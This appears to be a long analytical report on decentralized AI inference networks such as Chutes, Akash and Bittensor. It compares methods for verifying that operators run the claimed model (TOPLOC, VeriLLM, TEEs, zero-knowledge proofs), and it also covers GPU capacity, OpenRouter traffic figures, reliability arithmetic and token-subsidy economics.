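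TOPLOC flagged no honest runs and missed no dishonest ones in this test. But Ong and colleagues chose the limit of 38 after looking at these same error statistics, so new hardware or longer answers might produce some errors. The large gap between honest and dishonest runs suggests that TOPLOC would still detect an operator who swaps in an entirely different model.

TOPLOC is weaker against subtler cheating, such as using 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, which is an easy way for an operator to save memory. The difference is small enough that TOPLOC might detect it reliably only when the operator's and the verifier's machines have the same setup.

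TOPLOC can also miss an operator who has a small model write the answer and then runs the finished text through the large model once. That pass takes little computing time and produces a genuine fingerprint from the large model for text it didn't write. To catch this, the auditor also has to check that the large model would have generated those words. INTELLECT-2 included a separate check on how the machines selected words.

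*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a check like this. The network randomly picks several machines to audit each answer, and a machine can't tell whether it is answering a customer or auditing another machine. To keep auditors from approving everything without doing the work, the design makes each one commit to its own numbers before learning which of them it must reveal. If the auditors reject an answer, the operator can appeal to a larger group. The design assumes that most potential auditors across the network are honest.

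They tested it on a network of ten machines with one model, Qwen2.5-7B. It detected more than 99.8% of attempts to pass off a small model's text and more than 99.9% of attempts to use a quantized model. About a third of the activations matched exactly when an Apple computer and an Nvidia GPU both ran the full model, but fewer than 1% matched when the GPU ran a quantized version. These figures are encouraging, but the main results don't include a false-flag rate, which Lin and Zhang's scheme depends on most.

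Wang and colleagues say that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference, but their formula would give 80% for their own speed test. The formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, so it gives 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. In the speed test, the prompt had 512 text tokens and the answer had 128.

They measured a much smaller delay in that test. Verification took 3.5% of the 1.37-second response time, although they also give an average of 0.78%. Several auditors work at the same time, so the delay understates the total GPU time. A few percent per auditor seems a safer estimate than 1% overall.

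### Auditing without a GPU

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) aims to let auditors work without a large GPU. The operator calculates a short cryptographic tag from the activations in all of the model's layers. If the operator changes any activations later, they will no longer match the tag. The auditor then picks some layers and requests specific activations, along with proofs that they belong to the tag, and can use them to recheck small pieces of the calculation.

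A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters took about ten seconds to produce an answer. Producing the tag and proofs added 0.97% to that time for the operator, and checking them took another 0.12%. The researchers ran 100 attacks, each with ten random seeds, and report that their method detected 96%, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. The attacks included small changes to the prompt, which Ong and colleagues had already said would be hard for TOPLOC to catch. As might be expected, TOPLOC did worse in this test, run by the developers of a competing method, than in its own developers' test.

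The auditor sees only a sample of the calculation, so cheating may go undetected. The method also needs a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept a copy of them could forge proofs.

Raising the detection rate from 83% to 96% would make little difference to Lin and Zhang's scheme. With a seven-day window and the same safety factor, the number of audits would fall from 0.35 to 0.30 a day. A low false-flag rate matters much more, because the scheme can't work without one.

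### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Generating Privacy-Preserving Personalized Advice with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and LLMs* (2025) describes zkLLM, a system that applies this idea to language models. The model's owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the parameters, then proves that an answer came from running the model with exactly those parameters. An open-weight model's parameters don't need to be kept secret, but the proof would still be useful because it covers every step of the calculation.

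These proofs are very slow to produce. Ong and colleagues report that zkLLM takes 986 seconds to prove one text token from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 803 seconds to check the proof. At that speed, proving an answer of 2,000 text tokens would take about 23 days. Baser and colleagues instead report 803 seconds to produce a proof and about four seconds to check it. The difference matters to whoever checks the proof, but either way the operator spends more than 13 minutes producing it.

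Much of the difficulty with zero-knowledge proofs comes from translating the model into the simple arithmetic that proof systems can handle. Some parts of a language model, such as the step that turns scores into probabilities, are still hard to translate. *NanoZK* proposes proving one layer at a time, without a secret setup. Zero-knowledge proofs would have to become thousands of times faster to be practical for a chat service.

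### Trusted execution environments

TEEs instead stop the operator from changing the software unnoticed. When software starts in the sealed area, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of it and signs the result with a key built into the chip. A customer can check that this signed fingerprint, called an attestation, came from a genuine chip and matches the software they expected.

If that software loads only a model file with the right fingerprint, the attestation also shows which model is answering. Nobody has to run the model a second time, so checking a long answer takes no more work than checking a short one. Owners need hardware that supports attestation, which reduces the number of machines that can join.

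The customer has to know the correct fingerprint, ideally by building the software from published code. Many customers will let the gateway check for them, which means trusting the gateway. On Chutes, attestation covers only models with a TEE label.

Attackers have found ways around TEEs. Wang and colleagues mention side channels, where an attacker works out secrets from indirect signs, such as how long the processor takes to fetch data. Someone who can open up the machine has more options, and on a permissionless network the machine belongs to the person the TEE is supposed to keep out. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could produce attestations for software the chip never ran. TEEs also make everyone depend on the chip maker, who decides which chips count as genuine.

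For large models, TEEs still look like the most practical option for a customer who wants evidence about every answer. They make cheating much harder than on an ordinary machine, but a skilled and determined machine's owner might still manage it.

### What encryption hides, and from whom

TEEs can also keep prompts private. Most internet services encrypt messages on the way to the server, but the server decrypts them, so the owner of an ordinary machine can read every prompt. Lin and Zhang accept this and would send outside workers only jobs that customers have agreed to expose.

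With end-to-end encryption, the customer encrypts the prompt with a key that belongs to the TEE. The gateway passes the prompt along, but only the software inside the TEE can decrypt it.

| Setup | Can the gateway read the prompt? | Can the machine's owner read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | Usually | Yes |
| TEE, with the gateway decrypting the prompt first | Yes | Not if the TEE works |
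| TEE with end-to-end encryption | Not if the TEE works | Not if the TEE works |

Even with end-to-end encryption, the gateway's operator can usually see which account sent the request, which model it was for, roughly how long it was and when it arrived. The machine's owner can see when the GPU is busy, and can always switch it off.

Privacy makes replay audits harder because the auditor needs to see the prompt to run it again. Lin and Zhang's design restricts access to prompts until the audit period ends, then deletes them. In VeriLLM, the first group of auditors receives the full prompt and answer, so more strangers see the conversation. A network could run the audits inside TEEs, but then it would be relying on TEEs anyway.

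If encryption prevents a node operator from reading prompts, it also prevents the operator from rejecting them based on their content. The operator can still refuse to run a particular model or stop serving altogether, but can't refuse only certain requests, such as those for malware. With end-to-end encryption, the gateway can't filter requests by content either, although it can still close a customer's account.

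Supporters of these networks say that hiding requests from node operators is a large part of the appeal. A doctor or lawyer can use a stranger's GPU without showing the owner a client's records, and nobody can pressure operators into censoring topics they can't see. The same privacy also protects someone planning a cyberattack. An ordinary host that notices a suspicious series of requests can investigate and cut the person off, but operators who see only encrypted text have to wait for a complaint or other outside evidence.

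A network could combine privacy with monitoring by putting a filter inside the TEE. The filter would read each prompt and block certain requests without showing the text to anyone, and the attestation would prove that the filter was running. But someone would have to decide what to block, and users who didn't want a filter could look for a machine without one.

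## How much capacity is there, and how reliable is it?

Honest, private machines are of little use if there are too few of them or they keep going offline. Networks often advertise their size as a number of GPUs, which can mean GPUs that are registered, available or in use. Registered GPUs are those whose owners have signed up, and some of them may be switched off or may not exist. Available GPUs are online and waiting for a customer. GPUs in use have a customer, although someone who rents a machine on Akash may not be sending it any prompts. The number of text tokens served measures the work done, so it is the closest of these figures to what customers get.

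The number of text tokens a GPU generates depends on how many requests it receives and how many it processes at once. Lin and Zhang assume that a home graphics card generates 100 text tokens a second when it answers one request at a time, and 1,600 when it processes many together. Over a full day, the same card would generate about 9 million text tokens at the lower rate and 138 million at the higher one.

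### Counting GPUs

A November 2024 copy of Akash Network's dashboard listed 645 GPUs, of which customers were using 427 and 218 were free. An article could have accurately given any of these three figures as the network's GPU count, so such figures are easy to mix up.

In June 2026, the crypto news site AMBCrypto reported from Akash's statistics that the network had 61 active providers and 217 available GPUs, about nine fewer than the day before. This is close to the 218 of 2024, but we can't tell the size of the network without knowing how many GPUs were in use. If customers were using 60% of them, the average Akash Network gives in its summary of 2025, the total would have been about 540. The summary also mentions more than 1,000 GPUs "deployed across the network", which might be a peak or might include machines that had since left.

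The number of available GPUs can fall because customers rented more of them or because owners left. According to the crypto exchange MEXC, the research firm Messari found that Akash had more leases in the first quarter of 2026 but fewer available GPUs and less revenue, so the fall didn't simply reflect a growing business.

The most direct test of capacity is to try to rent a GPU. *Akash Network*, an undated review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes failed attempts to rent a single H200, one of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, and its predecessor, the H100. The reviewers then tried an AMD data-center GPU and two of Nvidia's gaming cards, including the RTX 4090, and gave up after a few hours without a bid, although Akash supposedly had 64 active providers at the time. A customer who needed a GPU that afternoon would have had to go elsewhere. The reviewers concluded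 that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads", but one session is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and an order on Akash can also fail because the customer's price limit is too low or the specification is too narrow.

The number of registered GPUs is the least reliable count, because a machine's owner controls the software that reports its hardware. Owners have a reason to lie wherever a network pays them for being connected. In April 2024, io.net faced "spoofed" GPUs, which were machines registered with graphics cards they didn't have. The number of spoofed GPUs is unconfirmed, as is the number of genuine ones on io.net today. Networks can catch this kind of fraud by giving each machine a task that only the claimed GPU could finish in time. Gonka's contests reward operators for the computing power they demonstrate, regardless of what hardware they claim to have.

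The current number of GPUs on Chutes is also unconfirmed. For Chutes, the better evidence is the number of text tokens it serves.

### Counting text tokens

OpenRouter, the gateway that disconnected three providers after HD Moore's test, publishes how many text tokens each provider processes for OpenRouter's customers, so the counts don't depend on the providers' own claims. Copies of OpenRouter's *Providers* from May 1 and its list from May 12 give daily figures for Chutes, io.net, AkashML (Akash's inference service) and Phala, a crypto network that runs models inside TEEs. *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), by the cloud cost tracker Vantage, gives figures for August 26. Vantage's *Methodology* explains that it takes the counts from OpenRouter's public pages, so its figures aren't an independent measurement.

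The table compares the networks with three ordinary hosts, in billions of text tokens a day.

| Provider | May 1, 2026 | May 12, 2026 | August 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 20.0 | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| AkashML | 2.2 | 4.8 | 26.1 |
| io.net | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Phala | 1.3 | 1.9 | 69.6 |
| DeepInfra (ordinary host) | 111.9 | 169.8 | 527.7 |
| Together (ordinary host) | 31.8 | 14.3 | 163.8 |
| Fireworks (ordinary host) | 6.2 | 12.7 | 50.3 |

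All four networks were answering requests in August. On one day that month, they handled about 108 billion text tokens together, or 0.6% of the roughly 18.4 trillion handled by all the providers that Vantage tracked. DeepInfra alone handled nearly five times as much as the four combined.

Chutes, the best-known of the four, lost half its OpenRouter traffic between May and August, while most of the others grew. By November 27, DeepInfra was serving 2.7 trillion text tokens a day, according to Vantage. Chutes's exact traffic for November is unconfirmed. It was not among the top 15 providers, but the cutoff was about 610 billion tokens a day, more than 60 times its August traffic.

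Phala grew more than fiftyfold between May and August. In November, it was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter disconnected, according to Miller. Traffic through a gateway therefore partly reflects the gateway's decisions.

### Chutes' 160 billion

Chutes' own figures are much higher than OpenRouter's. Own Your Mind's *Chutes*, an analysis from around April 2026, reports that Rayon Labs had been claiming 160 billion text tokens a day since March. Chutes' daily volume on OpenRouter had peaked at about 42 billion tokens on February 7 and dropped to 6.8 billion by April, less than a twentieth of the claimed figure.

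The April figure of 6.8 billion a day is probably too low to be typical. OpenRouter's May 1 list also gives Chutes a monthly total of 914.6 billion, or about 30 billion a day. Unless that total covers a different period, the April figure must reflect an unusually quiet day or an incomplete count. Providers' daily traffic can vary widely: SiliconFlow, an ordinary host, went from 56 billion to 497 billion in the eleven days between the two May lists. Using the monthly average, Chutes' claim is about five times its OpenRouter traffic instead of 24 times.

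Own Your Mind offers three explanations for the gap:

- Most of Chutes' customers may come directly to its website or programming interface and never pass through OpenRouter.
- The 160 billion may have been true once and then gone out of date. OpenRouter had been sending Chutes a lot of requests for one DeepSeek variant, and that traffic dried up.
- The number may never have been accurate.

The first explanation is more plausible than it might sound. *The inference opportunity* (Vickery, 2026), an investor's report on companies that serve open-weight models, puts Fireworks at 13 trillion text tokens a day. Fireworks handled only 12.7 billion on OpenRouter on May 12, or about 0.1% of that. The gap doesn't suggest that Fireworks made up the rest, since big customers usually buy directly from a host. For the 160 billion to be right, Chutes would need to get only about four-fifths of its traffic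 from outside OpenRouter.

OpenRouter's numbers therefore can't disprove Chutes' claim, because they give only a minimum for its total traffic. They are, however, evidence against accounts of rapid growth. TAO Daily's undated article *Chutes AI Emerges as Top Open Source Inference Provider on OpenRouter* reported that Chutes was processing over 40 billion text tokens a day on OpenRouter and had overtaken DeepInfra, Amazon and Alibaba. By August 2026 it was processing less than a quarter of that there. Direct customers might have made up the difference, but that would need evidence.

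Chutes' *Network Stats* has sections for users and total text tokens, but the user count leaves out people who use Chutes through services such as OpenRouter. The hourly files that Chutes publishes for its auditors would be a better source for the token total.

Even a confirmed total wouldn't show how much work the miners do, because it would include prompts and any requests that Chutes passed to outside companies. Vantage assumes that prompts make up 80% of traffic when it has no better data. A GPU processes prompts much faster than it generates text, so processing 160 billion tokens is much less work than generating 160 billion.

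If both companies' figures are right, Fireworks, a large host, handles about 80 times as much as Chutes, so the dispute over Chutes' claim hardly affects the comparison.

### Which GPUs can run a large model?

A count of GPUs also says little about which models a network can serve. To answer quickly, a machine has to keep all of a model's parameters in GPU memory. Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, which is half a byte:

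1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

A server with eight 80 GB data-center GPUs has 640 GB of memory, enough for the 500 GB model plus 140 GB for customers' conversations. Gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 have 24 GB each, so the same model needs at least 21 of them. That leaves only 4 GB for conversations, so a real service would need more cards.

The largest open-weight models are already larger than this example. OpenRouter's *Chutes* lists six models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, its parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so it needs at least 18 of the 80 GB GPUs or 59 gaming cards.

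Three of the other models on that list have between 27 and 31 billion parameters and need 14 to 16 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so each would fit on one gaming card. Volunteers and hobbyists could realistically serve these models. Lin and Zhang suggest that open networks start with them, on jobs that can wait a few seconds, such as translating documents or labeling data. Akash Network is also trying to attract owners of gaming cards. In early 2026 it opened sign-ups for Homenode, a test program that lets people contribute an RTX 4090 or similar card for inference.

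A network with 10,000 gaming cards might have plenty of capacity for small models but almost none for Kimi K3, because its memory, though sufficient in total, would be spread across thousands of homes.

### Splitting one model across the internet

Petals spreads the layers of a large model over several volunteers' machines, so no single machine needs enough memory for the whole model. But this makes the model slow. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so the machines have to pass their results along the whole chain to produce a single token. Each token also depends on all the earlier ones, so work on the next token can't start until the last machine in the chain has finished.

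Suppose that the 21 gaming cards are in 21 different homes and that sending a message from one home to the next takes 50 milliseconds. There are 20 steps between the machines and one more to return the new text token to the start:

21 × 0.05 seconds = 1.05 seconds per text token

An answer of 500 text tokens would take almost nine minutes, even if the GPUs computed instantly. Kimi K3 on 59 cards would take about three seconds per text token, or 25 minutes for the same answer. Inside a data center, the delay between GPUs is so short that it hardly matters.

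Faster GPUs don't help much, because most of the time is spent waiting for the network. Adding machines increases the delay unless they allow a shorter chain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this delay as one of the main problems for open networks in *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*. Their draft proposes giving each step a deadline and sending the work to another machine if the first is running late.

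Petals' own results roughly match the estimate. In 2022, its developers reported about one text token a second for BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, BLOOM needs at least eight 24 GB cards, so network delay alone would add 0.4 seconds per text token, limiting the speed to 2.5 a second. They later reported up to four text tokens a second for Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters. At 4 bits, Falcon fits on four cards, and the formula gives a maximum of five a second. The real system was slower in both cases because the formula leaves out the time GPUs spend calculating. Volunteers' hardware and connections also vary.

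Parallax, a newer system from the company Gradient, is designed to choose better chains. It first assigns layers to machines based on their memory and the speed of their connections. For each request, it then picks the fastest available route through those machines, and it can combine layers from different copies of the model. Putting more layers on each powerful machine shortens the chain, and choosing machines near each other reduces the delay at each step. If Parallax cut that delay from 50 milliseconds to 10, the 21-card example would produce almost five text tokens a second, which would be slow but usable for chat. Its actual speed with a trillion-parameter model over home internet connections is unconfirmed.

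Vickery describes another technique, "speculative decoding", which can produce more than one text token per trip along the chain. A small, fast model guesses the next few text tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If four guesses are right, one trip yields at least four text tokens. This works better for predictable text, such as repetitive computer code.

A long chain can also work on several customers' requests at once, like an assembly line. With 21 requests in progress, each customer still waits about a second per text token, but the whole chain might produce 20 tokens a second. Splitting a model is therefore more useful for processing a large batch of documents by tomorrow than for a conversation.

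Chutes avoids this delay because a miner keeps the whole model on GPUs in one place. The delay is a serious obstacle to running the largest models without data centers.

### Speed and outages

There is little public data on how fast these networks are. LMSpeed's *Chutes* (2025), a page on a speed-testing site, gives an average of 29.75 text tokens a second and a latency of 3.02 seconds, presumably the wait before the answer starts. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 20 seconds, compared with nearly nine minutes on the hypothetical chain of gaming cards. The averages come from just 35 tests of two models, the latest in December 2025 or earlier. They show that Chutes could respond at a normal reading speed, but they don't measure how it performs when demand is high or with a model like Kimi K3.

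Current uptime and error rates for Chutes, AkashML and io.net are unconfirmed, and so is how they compare with an ordinary host serving the same model. Chutes' terms don't promise any particular uptime. A fair comparison would send the same prompts to the same model on Chutes and on an ordinary host, at the same times of day, and count the errors. OpenRouter is well placed to do this. According to its *Uptime Optimization*, it tracks every provider's response times, error rates and availability, and uses them to route each request.

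Ordinary hosts often have problems too. Baseten, which had about as much OpenRouter traffic as Chutes in August, had six incidents between October 20 and November 5, according to Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Kimi-K3 on Model APIs. Dedicated Inference is not affected* (2026). One was a major outage of a fast version of a DeepSeek model. The others were minor and mostly affected a single model or type of request. During "elevated errors", such as those for Kimi K3 on November 5, more requests than usual fail, but the rest still go through.

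Calculating an uptime percentage from the six incidents in 17 days would require knowing how long each one lasted and how many requests failed. Counting incidents also makes a host that reports every minor fault look less reliable than one that reports only major failures.

Open-weight models help with reliability because several hosts can serve the same model. Kimi K3, for example, has had problems at Baseten, but Chutes has also offered it through OpenRouter. A customer who got errors from one host could try the other, and OpenRouter can switch between them automatically. This works without a blockchain, as long as the hosts don't all fail at once.

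### Three machines at 90%

Supporters of decentralized networks often argue that many unreliable machines can add up to a reliable service. The arithmetic is on their side, with some conditions. Suppose that three machines each have the whole model loaded, and each is available 90% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are down is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

At least one machine is therefore available 99.9% of the time. In general, if machine *i* is available with probability *aᵢ*, the availability of the group is:

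1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

A machine that is available 90% of the time would be down for more than 36 days a year. If failures were independent, three such machines would all be down at once for less than nine hours a year. Lin and Zhang use the same example for home computers but warn that real failures are not independent.

A small shared risk is enough to spoil the result. Suppose that the three machines depend on one central server, and it is down 1% of the time. The availability of the service is then:

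0.99 × 0.999 = 98.9%

If customers can reach a group of three machines only through a central server that is up 99% of the time, the service is down about four days a year instead of nine hours. Adding more machines can't raise availability above 99%, because customers can't use any of them when the central server is down. Chutes has this structure, and how often its central server fails is unconfirmed.

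Machines can also fail together even without a central server. Home users in the same country tend to switch off their computers at night, and neighbors lose power in the same storm. A bad software update can break every machine that installs it. Lin and Zhang would put copies of each model in places with different power supplies and internet connections, and would keep some dependable machines as a fallback. In their design, the operator could run those machines itself, which would make the service more reliable but also more dependent on the operator.

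Data centers have the same weakness. On November 30, Baseten reported errors across models in one of its US clusters because of an outage at a company it relied on, according to outages.live's *Elevated errors for models deployed in single US cluster* (2026). Extra copies of a model in that cluster might not have helped, but copies in another cluster could have.

The formula also assumes that each spare machine is ready to take over. Vickery notes that loading a large language model from scratch can take more than ten minutes, so a GPU that is online but has a different model in memory can't take over right away. A machine that is already full of other customers' requests can't either. If three machines normally share the work and two fail, the third may answer so slowly that customers give up.

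Switching machines in the middle of an answer is harder still. While a model writes, the GPU stores calculations about the conversation so far. If the machine goes offline, its replacement has to get a copy of them or redo them from the text. This is quick for a short chat, but it could cause a noticeable pause in a programming task with hundreds of pages of context.

For a model split across many homes, the arithmetic works in the opposite direction. The chain of 21 gaming cards needs every one of them, so if each is available 90% of the time, the whole chain works only this often:

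0.9²¹ = 11%

The network could fix this by putting each part of the model on three machines. Each part would then be available 99.9% of the time, and all 21 parts together about 98% of the time, which leaves about a week of downtime a year. The network would need 63 gaming cards to do the job of one eight-GPU server, and each token would still take a second.

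## Do customers or new tokens pay for the service?

Spare machines cost money even when idle. On Chutes, customers cover part of the bill and newly created tokens cover the rest. People who follow Bittensor disagree about the proportions, and the most widely quoted estimate probably understates the customers' share.

### Pine Analytics' estimate

That estimate comes from Pine Analytics' *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (2026), a skeptical report from March. Pine, a research firm, put Chutes' share of Bittensor's emissions at 14.4%, or about 518 of the 3,600 TAO created each day. TAO was trading at about $275, which gives:

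518 × $275 × 365 = about $52 million a year

Pine estimated that customers were paying only $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year, so the network was issuing $22 to $40 in tokens for every dollar they paid.

Pine also worked out what Chutes would have to charge without emissions. It divided the value of a day's emissions by the number of text tokens that Chutes processed in a day, which it put at 101 billion:

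$142,500 / 101,000 million = $1.41 per million text tokens

Together, an ordinary host, charged about $0.88 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and DeepSeek V3 cost $0.40 to $0.80. Pine concluded that without subsidies, Chutes would cost 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as ordinary hosts.

But the $1.41 is based on the market value of the new tokens, not the cost of running the GPUs. Miners get only 41% of a subnet's rewards under Bittensor's standard split. If we count only their share, the break-even price drops to $0.58, which is within the range ordinary hosts were charging.

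Even this comparison is rough. Chutes' figure is an average over all its models, while the other prices are for single models. Ordinary hosts may also be selling below cost, since Pine says some use venture capital to keep prices low.

The same correction lowers the ratio of subsidy to revenue. Miners receive 41% of the $52 million, or about $21 million, which is 9 to 16 times revenue across Pine's range.

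### Do miners receive TAO at all?

Seth Bloomberg of Unsupervised Capital objected to this way of counting, according to TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal*. Fortune (2025) describes his firm as a hedge fund dedicated to Bittensor, so he has a financial interest in the answer.

Bloomberg pointed out that Chutes' miners earn its alpha token, not TAO. He also said Chutes was receiving 0% of new TAO at the time and still rewarding its miners. TAO Daily's *Chutes Emissions Are at a Post-dTAO Low* also reported a sharp drop, but still called Chutes the subnet with the highest emissions. Pine's 14.4% may have quickly become outdated, because the rules at the time gave a subnet no new TAO if people withdrew more than they staked.

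Bloomberg is right about the mechanics, but the alpha that miners receive is also newly created. To pay for servers, a miner sells alpha to the pool for TAO, then sells the TAO for dollars. The TAO in the pool came either from emissions or from people who bought alpha. If the blockchain stops adding TAO, the subsidy continues at the expense of alpha holders, because miners then draw only on the buyers' money and the price of alpha tends to fall.

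It therefore makes sense to value the subsidy at the price of alpha. The crypto data site DefiLlama gave a price of $10.83 on November 26, 2026. If Chutes issues alpha at the same rate as Targon and has kept the standard division, its miners share 2,952 alpha a day:

2,952 × $10.83 × 365 = about $11.7 million a year

The price of alpha has fallen by 35% in thirty days. At the earlier price, the same amount of alpha would have been worth about $18 million a year.

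Miners may not get that much when they sell, because each sale lowers the price. One day's pay, about $32,000, is small compared with the $35 million of TAO in the pool. But a year's pay is about a third of the pool, so the price depends on a steady supply of buyers or new TAO.

The subsidy ratio also depends on the price of TAO, because alpha trades against it. Pine's 518 TAO a day would have been worth $60 million a year at the $320 that Own Your Mind used in April, and $40 million at the $212 that DefiLlama's *TAO* gave in August. The ratio can therefore rise or fall by a third even if the number of customers and GPUs stays the same.

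### What customers pay

Pine's revenue estimate now looks too low. DefiLlama's monthly figures for Chutes add up to $1.39 million for the first quarter of 2026, close to the $1,355,176 that Chutes reported for a 90-day period, according to TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes’ NS*. At DefiLlama's rate, annual revenue would be about $5.6 million, more than twice Pine's upper figure.

The table shows how much the ratio depends on these choices. It keeps Pine's $52 million for total emissions.

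| Annual customer revenue | All emissions, per dollar of revenue | Miners' share, per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million (Pine's lower figure) | $40 | $16 |
| $2.4 million (Pine's upper figure) | $22 | $9 |
| $5.6 million (first quarter of 2026, annualized) | $9 | $4 |

DefiLlama's figures may not be independent of Chutes, because customers mostly pay outside the blockchain. The payments include subscriptions, pay-as-you-go use, private hosting and "sponsored inference", where someone other than the user pays.

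Revenue isn't growing either. It was about $495,000 in both April and May, then dropped to $376,000 in June. In August, the last full month on record, it was $388,111, a rate of about $4.7 million a year. TAO Daily's *From $0 to $6M, Chutes Achieves Explosive Revenue Growth* had put the annual rate at about $6 million in October 2025.

Based on August's revenue and November's alpha price, miners received about $2.50 in new tokens for each dollar customers paid. The figure is rough because the dates don't match, but it isn't far from Chutes' own account. Early in the year, Chutes said revenue covered 30% to 40% of its daily costs, which left emissions to cover $1.50 to $2.33 for each dollar of revenue.

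Some of the customers' money may also have come from emissions. About 10% of Chutes' revenue came from Affine, another Bittensor subnet, and several other subnets are customers too. Of the $1,355,176, Chutes received $819,696 in ordinary money from consumers and businesses. The remaining 40% was presumably in crypto, though customers that aren't subnets can also pay in crypto.

Chutes can pass revenue to miners indirectly by using it to buy alpha, which supports the token's price. Chutes, Targon and a third computing subnet, Lium, had introduced such buybacks by late 2025, according to TAO Times' *Jason Calacanis Backed Bittensor Fund*. It is unconfirmed whether Chutes still buys back alpha, and DefiLlama records no revenue going to Chutes token holders in 2026.

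### The $43 million quarter

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026) reports that users paid Bittensor's subnets about $43 million for inference, training and other services in the first quarter of 2026. BlockEden, which sells blockchain infrastructure, says this excludes emissions. The figure is much higher than Pine's estimate of $3 million to $15 million a year for the whole network.

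The three subnets that BlockEden names account for only about $4 million of the $43 million. Chutes earned about $1.4 million that quarter. BlockEden cites a projected $10.4 million a year for Targon, or $2.6 million a quarter. The third, Templar, is a training project that Pine says had no external revenue. The other subnets would have had to earn the remaining $39 million or so, and most of them have published no revenue figures.

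BlockEden also reports $100 million in "cumulative inference volume" for Chutes. Own Your Mind gives $100 million as the market value of Chutes' token, so BlockEden may have confused the two.

DefiLlama's page on TAO attributes the $43 million to Canonical Labs. *Bittensor and TAO* (2026), an analysis of the network's finances, found no original source or published method for the figure and treats it as unverified. It says the figure could still be right, since no independent dashboard covers every subnet. That seems unlikely, because much of the money would have to come from subnets that have never reported any.

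Targon is a stronger example for Bittensor. *Bittensor and TAO* puts Targon's emissions at about $18 million a year, or $1.70 per dollar of its projected $10.4 million in revenue, though nobody has audited that projection. Dippy, a chatbot app with a reported 8.6 million users, moved its entire backend to Targon.

### The end of free use

Chutes has been trying to reduce its dependence on emissions. On February 27, 2026, it announced the end of an offer that had given early users 200 free requests a day. It also capped each subscriber's usage at five times the subscription price, measured at pay-as-you-go rates, and removed several of the largest models from its $3 plan.

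*Community Announcement* (Agar, 2026), written for the company, lists the heaviest users on each plan. One customer on the $20 plan used $6,488 worth of inference in 30 days, or 324 times the plan's price. Even the fifth-heaviest user on the $3 plan used inference worth 56 times the plan's price. These were extreme cases, and the company expected 85% of users to notice no change.

Three weeks later, *From Volume to Value* (Agar, 2026) reported that Chutes was processing 45% fewer text tokens than six weeks before, while revenue was down by only a quarter. The lost traffic included about 20 billion text tokens a day from a sponsored free service on OpenRouter and another 10 billion a day from a privately hosted model that cost nine times as much as it earned.

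The free offer accounted for a further 10 billion a day. It had about 11,000 users, who cost Chutes about $6 each per month, or $66,000 in total. Dividing that by a month's traffic gives:

$66,000 / 300,000 million = $0.22 per million text tokens

This is far below Pine's $1.41, though free users may have chosen cheaper models than paying customers did.

Chutes earned about $0.14 per million text tokens in mid-March and, according to Chutes (2026), a record $0.34 by July 20. Combined with DefiLlama's revenue figures, these rates imply that daily volume fell from about 101 billion text tokens in March to about 36 billion in July. Volume fell by nearly two-thirds but daily revenue by only 14%, so the lost traffic had brought in very little money.

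Pine doubts that Chutes can raise prices much further, because customers can get the same open-weight models elsewhere and the request format is standard. *Bittensor and TAO* suggests that some customers use Chutes for things ordinary hosts won't provide, such as access without identity checks. These customers might accept higher prices or stop using AI inference. Nobody has published the data needed to tell how many such customers there are.

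### When is the next halving?

Pine expected the next halving of TAO emissions in late 2026 or 2027, and Own Your Mind puts it at about December 14, 2026. Both are wrong according to Bittensor's supply schedule.

A halving happens when the total number of TAO issued reaches a set level. The first came on December 14, 2025, at 10.5 million, which is half of the 21 million that can ever exist. The next comes after half of the remainder, another 5.25 million:

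5,250,000 / 3,600 = 1,458 days, or about four years

The next halving is due in December 2029 at the earliest, and probably later, because the blockchain returns some fees to the supply of unissued TAO. Tokenomist, a token data service, puts it around 2029, while DefiLlama's August estimate of about 1,340 days implies 2030.

A TAO halving cuts the TAO going into the subnets' pools in half. This could lower the price of alpha, though it doesn't reduce the amount of alpha that miners receive. Bloomberg calls TAO halvings "largely orthogonal" to miners' income, which is true of the number of tokens but not of their value. He himself credits a rise in TAO's price with increasing miners' budgets by about 70%.

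Chutes' miners may face a different halving sooner. Each subnet's alpha has its own limit of 21 million and its own schedule. If alpha follows the same pattern as TAO, its first halving comes when supply reaches 10.5 million. Chutes' alpha supply was 6.51 million in late November and has grown by roughly 10,000 a day since Bittensor introduced these tokens in February 2025, so it would reach that level around the end of 2027. Miners would then receive half as much alpha for the same work.

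### What can one GPU earn?

For someone with a gaming graphics card at home, the main running cost is electricity. Lin and Zhang calculate what an owner could earn on BeeNet, which charges customers $0.08 per million tokens of text output and gives the owner 70%, or $0.056. They assume the card uses 350 watts and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, so an hour of work costs $0.028.

That cost is the same whether the card is serving one customer or many at once, but the income depends on how many it serves. The daily figures below follow from their assumptions.

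| Text tokens per second | Electricity per million text tokens | Income per day | Electricity per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one request at a time) | $0.078 | $0.48 | $0.67 | −$0.19 |
| 400 | $0.019 | $1.94 | $0.67 | $1.26 |
| 1,600 | $0.005 | $7.74 | $0.67 | $7.07 |

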